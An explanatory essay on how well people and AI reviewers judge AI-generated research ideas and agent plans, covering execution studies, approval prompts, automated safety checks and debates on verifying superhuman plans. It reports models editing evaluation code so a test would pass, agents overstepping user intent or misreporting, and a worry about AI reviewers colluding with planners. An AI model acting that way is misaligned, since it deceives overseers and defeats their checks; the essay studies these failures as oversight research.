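Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and considered how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, almost all of them discussed the results. One reviewer pointed out that the AI-generated idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did not clearly improve on a basic prompt asking for empathy.

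Reviewers also paid much more attention to how the experiments were designed. They criticized missing comparisons with other methods, heavy computing requirements and doubtful generality, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist, and another chose two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. The people carrying out the ideas discovered these flaws, but a reviewer could have found them by looking up the datasets. However, nobody could have determined from reading the proposal whether an elaborate prompt would beat a simple one.

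### How well paper scores predicted results

Scores before and after execution were weakly related. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the experts' ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. AI ideas rated more exciting on paper tended to be rated somewhat less exciting after execution (a correlation of −0.32).

With only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also adds noise to the scores, which lowers the measured correlation. The study gives little reason to rely on judging ideas of this kind on paper, but it does not show that doing so is worthless.

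A correlation this low matters most to someone who funds only the best-looking proposals. If the true correlation is 0.17, an idea that scores two standard deviations above average on paper can be expected to score only 0.34 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.17) once carried out. This is regression to the mean, which happens because the highest scores are partly luck that does not carry over to the results.

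### Other explanations for the fall

Si and colleagues assigned the AI ideas at random rather than choosing them for their high scores, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the fall in the ideas' scores. If luck typically moves one idea's score by 1.5 points, it would move the average of 24 ideas by only about 0.3 (1.5/√24), far less than the fall of 1.88.

Changes made while carrying out the ideas probably do not explain why the AI's ideas fell in effectiveness. The people carrying them out made about three changes per idea in both groups, and reviewers rated the two groups almost equally faithful to the original ideas. The most serious changes affected six AI ideas that had called for people to judge the output, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these ideas had excited a reviewer precisely because it promised ratings from native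 speakers. Without these six ideas, effectiveness still falls by 1.92 points. If a plan fails because it needs an unaffordable study, the failure is also partly due to the plan.

A difference in effort is harder to rule out. People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea and 113 carrying out each expert idea. They may have worked less hard on ideas that seemed unpromising, or the AI ideas may have needed less work. Reviewers gave the code the same average score for both groups of ideas, which suggests carelessness was not the main cause.

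Reviewers probably also hold finished papers to a stricter standard than proposals, which may be why the overall score for the experts' ideas fell by 0.63 points. But the score for the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, so a standard that was equally strict for both groups would leave 1.35 points of that drop unexplained.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment does not make an idea less new. Reviewers may have recognized similarities to earlier work once they saw the method in detail. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else, in which case the later scores don't purely reflect quality either. Still, the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the model's proposals were more appealing than effective.

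### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a 2026 model. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a blind review. Six language models wrote proposals using only literature published through 2025, and eleven reviewers compared 96 of these proposals with 96 papers from 2026. The AI proposals scored 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers scored 71. The gap in presentation was only 4 points.

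This time reviewers expected the AI ideas to do worse. But the comparison was harder for the AI, because the human authors had already carried out their ideas and could revise or drop the ones that failed. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were written by AI, which may have lowered those proposals' scores. They also guessed this about 39% of the human papers. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and nobody carried out the AI proposals.

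In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced eight research projects and found that specific results or papers had led the researchers to revise part of the idea. In ten of the 26 pairs in a separate blind test, a judge who saw only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the version that had been carried out. Some of those rewrites might have worked better, but the judge had no evidence that they would.

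In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated research was 2.23 standard deviations below human research in idea quality and 0.90 below in execution. By contrast, the reviewers of the 2024 proposals favoured the AI's ideas.

### Running the experiments first

If an AI system can test its own ideas, reviewers can judge results as well as the proposal. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns a model's ideas into code and runs the experiments. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round for ten rounds. After each round, the model received the earlier results, combined ideas that had beaten the baseline, and tried some new ones.

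| Task | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve maths problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best human result in the maths task came from a student on a Stanford course, and the best in the other task came from a public contest. Most of the AI's ideas were not good. In the maths task, Claude Opus 4.5's new algorithms averaged 46.5%, slightly below the starting point, while its best idea reached 61.6%. The experiments showed which ideas to keep, as A/B tests do for websites, where most approved ideas fail to help.

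A system that learns from test scores can learn to exploit the test. Several times during early development, models changed the code so that the small language model could see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers then locked the evaluation settings. They also tried training a model to propose ideas that scored well. The average score of its ideas rose but the best score did not, and by the end 119 of the 128 proposals in a batch were versions of two simple ideas.

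The researchers did not check whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data. The 69.4% is probably a little too high, because it is the best of hundreds of attempts scored on the same set of problems.

### Predicting which idea will win

Testing every idea is often too expensive, so a good forecast would help researchers decide what to try first. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had performed better on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers.

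On 45 pairs of ideas, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, reached 60.0%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about 14 percentage points, so the system's lead over the experts is uncertain. But the scoring favoured the experts, because the system had to give the same answer whichever idea came first.

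The system was right about 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, while models without the special training did about as well as chance. Published papers mostly present methods that worked, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas from the Stanford project, some written by AI. It predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right about 21 of them (63.6%). If 60% of these ideas failed to beat the existing method, always predicting failure would have been almost as accurate.

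In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model that chose correctly in 77.1% of their pairs of research ideas, while GPT-5 did so in 61.1%. Their scoring also required consistent answers, so random guessing would score only 25%. A version of their model scored 67.5% on test pairs from Wen and colleagues, but no version reached 50% on pairs from fields outside language processing. Training on past results seems to help most with ideas similar to the training data.

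Choosing the better of two ideas is easier to score than deciding whether one plan is good enough. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the results left out. The models approved 74% of the proposals whose methods the conference's reviewers had rated unsound. A stricter prompt cut this to 20%, but it also cut approvals of sound proposals from 92% to 36%.

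If half of all proposals were sound, 55% of those approved with the ordinary prompt would be sound (92 out of 166), compared with 64% with the strict prompt (36 out of 56). The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound. The conference's reviewers had seen the full papers, so their ratings may partly reflect results that the models did not have. But when experts judged 327 of the proposals without seeing results, the models still approved about 65% of those the experts rejected.

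Agreement with experts is also an imperfect goal if experts predict results poorly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers. But the 77% applies to 92 pairs selected for clear, confident preferences. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' shared preferences could be wrong.

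The experts in Wen's study spent about nine minutes on each pair, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that its researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might improve their forecasts, but the reviewers' weak record in the Stanford study suggests that some uncertainty would remain.

### The cost of a failed idea

A new prompting method that doesn't beat existing ones is disappointing but not dangerous. In the 43-idea study, Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project, and negative results still taught people something. At that price, it is reasonable to approve many ideas that will fail. A forecaster who is right 64% of the time would pick the better of two ideas 14 more times in 100 than a coin flip would, which helps in deciding what to try first.

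The study measured the gap between how good a plan looks and how well it works. It does not show how often reviewers would approve an AI plan with a dangerous flaw, because the reviewers scored the merit of the ideas and the projects could do little harm. A reviewer might be poor at predicting which prompt works best but good at spotting a missing safety device, or the reverse.

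## People approving the plans and actions of AI agents

The Stanford researchers needed people to carry out the AI's ideas, but an AI agent can carry out its own plans. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a payment system or a computer's command line, so an agent following a bad plan can move money or delete files. Many agents therefore stop for approval, either once before they start or before each action.

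### What each kind of approval covers

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. The agent proposes a plan:

1. Find the files that nobody has opened for two years.
2. Copy them to the archive.
3. Delete the originals.

The manager can approve, reject or edit the plan. The agent then turns each step into actions, which are commands with the details filled in, such as the name of the folder to delete. If the agent also asks permission for each action, the manager may have to answer forty more questions.

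The manager can tell from the plan if the agent has left out the step of copying the files, but not which files the search will find or whether the archive has room for them. The action prompts show the exact folder, but only one command at a time, and the command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the copying worked.

Agents follow the plans they receive, at least at first. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two harmless lookups came first. Switching plans changed how often agents did a given lookup first by 60 to 99 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. On whole tasks, agents' success rates ranged from 19 points lower with a plan to 8 points higher, and in customer-service tasks the differences could all have been due to chance. Because the plans differed only in lookup order,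 the experiment provides little evidence of how much a better plan would help.

### Editing an assistant's plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested both kinds of approval with 248 people and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. Each person worked through six simulated tasks, three with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. Some people could edit the plans, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest watched the agent work alone. The table gives the share of tasks that ended correctly:

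| Task | Agent alone | People checked actions | People edited plans | People did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. This plan put both exchanges in one step, so the agent skipped one. People could fix this by splitting the step in two.

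But the step made sense as English. To see the flaw, a reviewer had to remember from the tutorial how the agent processed a plan. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 80% to 89% trusted this one, and 79% to 97% trusted the other two flawed plans. He and his colleagues think the plans misled people because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

The study's measure of trust is a little harsh, because it counts trust in any plan below the top rating as misplaced. One flawed plan, for paying a credit card bill, still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. It was not reasonable to trust the currency plan, which never worked unless somebody edited it.

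Editing lowered the average rating of correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and significantly reduced success at setting the alarms. A perfect plan can't be improved, so any editing mistake makes it worse, but people often changed the perfect plans they received anyway.

A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result either. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) ended wrongly, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could not have found this mistake by reading the plan, because the itineraries appeared only after the agent had started. Checking the actions raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%, so most people who could have corrected the mistake did not.

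GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which would make fewer of these mistakes. The participants were online workers who earned a five-pence bonus for each correct result, and people may be more careful with their own money.

### Asking what the plan assumes

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make reviewers think harder by asking them questions before they gave a verdict. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps), and the drafts repeated these errors.

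One group had to choose a step the AI had written and work out the assumptions behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither.

The people asked about assumptions accepted the fewest planted errors, and those asked "what if" accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. An appendix gives rates adjusted for differences between participants and tasks:

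| Questions | Adjusted rate of wrong judgements |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both | 42% |
| None | 52% |
| What if | 58% |

These rates include rejecting good work as well as accepting bad work. The appendix labels them "accuracy", but they appear to be error rates, since that reading fits both its discussion and the main results. The appendix also reports one uncorrected test in which the assumptions group did significantly better than the group with no questions. The questions about assumptions may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

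Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Of the twelve people they interviewed separately, six preferred the assumptions questions and four preferred "what if". The online participants gave their highest ratings to answering both kinds, but doing so did not make their judgements more accurate than answering the assumptions questions alone.

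The question "What if this step fails?" is close to the one reviewers ask in an FMEA, and it takes the list of steps for granted. A question about assumptions can lead a reviewer to doubt the list itself. One interviewee, who had only skimmed the draft at first, realised while answering such a question that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that nobody had given it. Alternatively, people may have responded better to the assumptions questions simply because GPT-4o had written them separately for each step of the plan, while the "what if" questions came from a template.

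### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

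Neither figure measures how carefully people review. Most commands are safe, so even a very careful person would approve nearly all of them. And a user who wants something different may reject a plan that contains no mistake.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automated check, which uses a language model to decide whether to block each action, stopped 937 (89%).

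| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts, a drop consistent with fatigue. But 17% is already very low, so most of the problem existed before fatigue could set in.

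Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It published the figures while making the automated check the default for most individual and team users, and it advertises that teams using the check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. These differences could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, given its size. An independent repeat of the test would be useful.

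The check does worse on realistic cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they meant, so those who read the prompt should be better at judging this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

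In the same evaluation, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates in the two tests, people would stop one or two of the dangerous commands and the check would stop about nine. The check would also block about 40 harmless commands, so roughly four in five of its blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the job. A person who reviewed only the blocked commands would have about 50 decisions to make instead of 10,000.

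People who regularly use AI agents seem to know that they miss some failures. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) gave 73 of them descriptions of failures, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done. The failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not, which could reflect either learning or hindsight bias. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether participants would actually have noticed the failures.

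### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several outages, and at times customers could not check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on the company's internal documents, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and named changes made with the help of generative AI as one factor. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer to approve such changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* adds that the briefing mentioned new uses of AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established.

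Amazon told Rogelberg that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that there is no such sign-off rule. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the company's explanation that an engineer had acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

Wharton and The Decoder both describe the extra reviews as fact. The two accounts could be partly compatible if managers proposed the rule but did not adopt it. The public evidence does not show whether this happened.

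If Amazon's explanation is right, the mistake was in the advice, so a review of the code alone might have found nothing wrong. A senior engineer who knew that the wiki page was out of date could have caught the mistake. The reported rule would have had a senior engineer review the change, but it could also have given senior engineers a long queue of mostly harmless changes to approve, much like Claude Code's prompts.

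### Language models as hazard analysts

Anthropic's automated check performed equally well however long a session lasted, so using a model as the reviewer avoids fatigue. But blocking an obviously dangerous command is easier than finding what is wrong with a design. Researchers have tested language models on finding design flaws by having them do FMEA and STPA.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied software that automatically plans radiation treatments for cancer. Two teams of experts had already done this kind of analysis on the software, and one team had listed 290 possible failures. Physicists, engineers and programmers who knew the software then asked four language models for failures the experts might have overlooked.

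The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 of them (23%) as too vague, implausible or irrelevant, such as the use of a type of scanner that the software does not support. Another 67 were duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes. Three of these had a risk priority number above 125, the team's threshold for high risk. The highest number, 360 (8 × 5 × 9), was for the risk that staff might skip a manual check because they assumed the software or a colleague had already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa thought this could happen, though they said their own procedures made it unlikely.

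The 79 new failures are a useful result, but a new group of human analysts might have found as many. Nair and colleagues had no such group for comparison, and when two hospital teams did FMEAs on the same antibiotics, each listed 33 failures that the other had missed. Nair and colleagues also removed every failure that the earlier experts had listed, so we can't tell from their study how many known hazards the models would have missed. The top-ranked failure resembles one from an earlier FMEA, where staff skipped a physics check because they trusted the automated plan too much. Nair and colleagues count it as new because they attribute it to confusion about who is responsible.

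The models gave failures in the radiation software an average risk priority number of 110, while the experts gave the same failures an average of 36. Most of the gap came from severity and detection. Nobody compared either set of scores with real incidents, so the experts may have scored the risks too low. A review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), lists inconsistent scoring as a weakness of language models and says people need to validate their output.

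There is less evidence on STPA. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out the analysis without human help and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more complete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) used an STPA tool built on a language model to analyse the tool itself. One hazard listed was that engineers would treat the results of a single run as settled when another run might give different ones. A simple precaution is to run the analysis several times and compare the lists, as one would with two teams of people.

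*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) measured how many planted errors two models caught when reviewing research papers rather than engineering plans. The models caught only a small fraction of the 145 errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught.

### When planner and reviewer share blind spots

A review helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose an AI planner puts a serious flaw in 10% of its plans, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any flaw, 2% of all plans pass review with a serious flaw. A second reviewer that also misses 20% of flaws, independently of the first, would cut this to 0.4%.

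Now suppose that 40% of the flaws come from a false belief that the planner and both reviewers share, so the reviewers miss all of these. They still miss 20% of the others. The share of plans that pass with a flaw is then

one reviewer: 0.10 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 5.2%

two reviewers: 0.10 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20²) ≈ 4.2%

The second reviewer now makes little difference, and a hundred more reviewers would not bring the figure below 4%. The backup guidance unit on Ariane 5 was useless for the same reason.

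*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make many of the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, AI reviewers could get better at finding ordinary mistakes but remain poor at finding those that the best AI planners still make.

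A model can also overlook its own mistakes even when it knows enough to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same kind of error in their own output and in text from someone else, and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for their own errors. This blind spot is easier to fix than a false belief because the model can review the text as if someone else had written it.

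Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI models from different developers as reviewers. They reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors.

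The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify that the records of Claude's reviews were its unedited output. Claude scored about the same when it reviewed its work in a new session (28.6%) as in the original conversation (27.1%), on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms.

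Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because Claude did not make them itself. If Claude writes something false because it believes it, a second copy of Claude will probably believe it too. A better experiment would collect mistakes the models made on their own, confirm them by running the code or checking the facts, and then see which reviewers find them.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help if both models rely on the same bad information. At Amazon, a model from another developer could easily have approved the same advice if it had consulted the same outdated wiki. To catch that mistake, a reviewer would need to check the wiki against the system it described, or test the change where it could do no harm.

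## Plans without precedent from planners more capable than their reviewers

Reviewers get much of their skill from precedent. They recognise problems they have met before, and they use building codes written after buildings failed and checklist items added after somebody forgot a step. An AI system that is better at design than its reviewers can propose plans unlike any they have seen, and can do so faster than anyone could build and test them.

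### Bridges stretched past experience

Precedent can also mislead reviewers when a design goes slightly beyond it. In his 1977 doctoral thesis, the engineer Paul Sibly studied bridges that failed because designers had extended existing methods to new situations. According to American Scientist, he and his adviser, A. C. Walker, noticed that the collapses had come about 30 years apart. Discover lists five:

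| Bridge | Year of collapse | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 |

Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote many books about failure, developed the idea further. In his account, engineers design the first bridges of a new type cautiously. Because those bridges stand, later designers build longer or lighter ones and forget why their predecessors were careful. Eventually an effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges destroys a later one.

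A change in size alone can make a proven design fail. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) recounts Galileo's stories of large ships and obelisks that broke although builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones. If a builder doubles every dimension, the weight grows eightfold but the cross-section that carries it grows only fourfold, so the stress doubles.

The West Gate Bridge collapsed during construction, killing 35 people, a few months after the collapse of a similar bridge in Wales killed four. Firth explains in *Learning from history* that both used steel box girders, a fairly new form that many designers had adopted during the 1960s. The engineer Scheer, quoted on the bridge engineer's blog The Happy Pontist (2010), thought more detailed calculation would have prevented "hardly any case" of failure he analysed. Often nobody had considered the cause of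 the failure beforehand.

The 30-year interval is much less convincing than the explanation. Brady, in *the 30 year failure cycle*, asks whether it could be coincidence. If three collapses fell at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that all four gaps would be at least 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ ≈ 0.0007

or about one in 1,400. But this assumes that nobody looked at the dates when choosing the collapses. With 20 serious collapses to choose from, there are 1,140 ways to pick three, and on average 0.8 of those sets would look this regular by luck.

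The forecast based on the cycle also allowed a wide range of dates. Petroski expected another failure around 2000, and American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) counts footbridges as the latest example, although London's Millennium Bridge swayed without collapsing. When a road bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Petroski told Discover that it might still be in the range. If seven years either way is close enough, a failure in half of all years would fit a 30-year cycle. Many bridges also fail for reasons unrelated to new designs. Engineers Ireland's *why do bridges fail* describes an American database in which failures peaked in 1993, the year of the great Mississippi and Missouri floods.

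Petroski's explanation doesn't depend on a fixed interval between failures. If AI systems can stretch a design in weeks instead of decades, engineers may have less time to notice small signs of trouble.

### Detectors that looked ridiculous

Some AI designs have no close precedent. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects gravitational waves, the faint distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. Laser beams travel along two four-kilometre arms at each observatory, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a search program called Urania to look for better layouts.

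Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, many more than a detector needs. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can move from one layout to another by gradually adjusting how much light each part transmits. A simulator calculates how faint a wave each version could detect. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania had found more than 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current design, even with Voyager's settings optimised for the same task.

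The best layouts for studying merged neutron stars were 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it should detect about 69 times as many of these events.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari says he would have called one design ridiculous if his students had brought it to him. He and his colleagues needed months to understand it. They worked on the designs in several steps:

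1. They set each part to let through as much light as possible, or as little, and removed it if the detector worked almost as well.
2. They worked out what the remaining parts did, such as turning the wave into a light signal or filtering out noise.
3. They changed one thing at a time in the simulator. In a design for detecting supernovae, they gave the mirrors infinite mass so that light could not push them. The signal lost about a thousandfold amplification, so the pressure of the light must have been causing it.
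4. They compared the designs with known theory. One design sent light round an extra three-kilometre loop, probably using a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier and nobody had tried.

The physicists found a precedent for that design, but only in theory. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of Urania's other techniques remain "completely alien" to the researchers. Simplifying a design can also reduce its performance. The simplified neutron-star design was half as sensitive as the original, which would cut detections by a factor of about eight.

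The simulator could expose some flaws. When Krenn and colleagues tested designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced layouts that worked only in very narrow bands around those frequencies. After simplifying their best designs, they found that some had unacceptable noise from heat in the mirror coatings. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Their simulations of small manufacturing errors showed that operators could correct for most of them, but that a few parts would need great precision.

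The simulator can't show whether physicists could keep every part of a real detector aligned and under control, or whether the real optics would have a problem that the simulator omits. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, nobody has built any of the layouts, though a small prototype in a Caltech laboratory could test the main physics. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), a newer search system, also scores its detectors with a simulator.

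However, looking strange is not a good reason to reject a design. Another program from Krenn's group proposed a simpler way to entangle particles of light that had never met. Krenn was convinced it must be wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis supported the design. In December 2024, a team in China built the experiment and it worked.

### A proof nobody had understood

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about puzzles made of many constraints. Each constraint links two unknowns so that the value of one determines the other. The best solution satisfies almost every constraint in some of these puzzles and hardly any in others. The conjecture is that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning a fast method for doing it would also solve a huge class of other difficult problems.

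*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, calling the proof's central construction "alien craziness". Almost nobody appeared to have understood the proof when it came out, but it had been verified in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof against fixed rules. The check works the same way however strange the proof is and whoever wrote it.

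People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI results. This is manageable for a famous conjecture because the statement is far shorter than the proof and many experts can read it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many, but not all, of the proofs in the October release have Lean versions. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the proofs without Lean versions "could have issues".

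An AI planner could also prove that the water tank will not overflow if the pump adds at most 100 litres a minute and the sensor averages the level over 60 seconds. If an installer then fits the 400-litre pump, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the tank. Any proof about a physical plan depends on conditions like these, which someone has to check on site. It is also harder to define "the plan does no serious harm" than "the tank does not overflow", because the definition would have to cover harms nobody has thought of.

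### Can people check a better planner's work?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human review will fail once AI systems are much more capable than people. He expects such a system to consider options that people don't, and its plans to work through a world that people only partly understand. He reasons that reviewers could foresee everything a plan would do only if the planner were much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that people could not safely check any plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI.

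Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner in the thirteenth century. Someone shown a correct design would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. They could build one, switch it on and feel the cold air, but they could not rule out other effects. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930. The gases cooled well, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer.

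AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks judging research is usually much easier than producing it, and that AI systems can help people judge work they could not assess alone. For example, a second AI could point out that the pump works faster than the sensor can respond, and a person who could not design the tank could confirm this with a few lines of arithmetic.

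This is a good argument about finding flaws, but approving a plan requires ruling them out. Suppose a plan has ten serious flaws, and a reviewer with AI help has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The reviewer is almost certain to find at least one and send the plan back. But the chance of finding all ten is only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so there is a 40% chance that at least one remains after the planner has fixed everything the reviewer found. The reviewer could repeat the search, but that won't help with flaws that the reviewer and the AI assistant are both unable to see.

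Christiano's argument is therefore a stronger reason to approve a plan when the assistants are more likely to find any flaw in it. For familiar designs, researchers can estimate that likelihood by testing the assistants on old plans whose flaws later became known. A plan without precedent has no comparable old plans, so assistants that find flaws in ordinary bridges or software may still miss them in the new plan. Yudkowsky also worries that a capable AI reviewer could cooperate with the planner against the people relying on the review.

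John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputed the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Computer science has counterexamples. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Turing's proof does not show that most practical plans are hard to check, because a reviewer can insist on a program simple enough to analyse.

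Wentworth also uses the more ordinary example of single-hose portable air conditioners. These blow indoor air outside, which draws warm air in through gaps in the house, yet people keep buying them. He and Christiano disagreed about how much this reduces cooling. Buyers can feel that the machine works but rarely compare it with a two-hose model. A direct comparison would reveal the flaw, so the example supports more testing as much as it supports pessimism about reviewers.

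Joe Carlsmith asked in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) whether people could rely on AI systems to do research on making AI safe. He expects experimental work to be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, because experiments can show that an idea is wrong. He hopes automated experimental research will help people learn to evaluate conceptual work. He suggests examining how an AI produced its work as well as the work itself.

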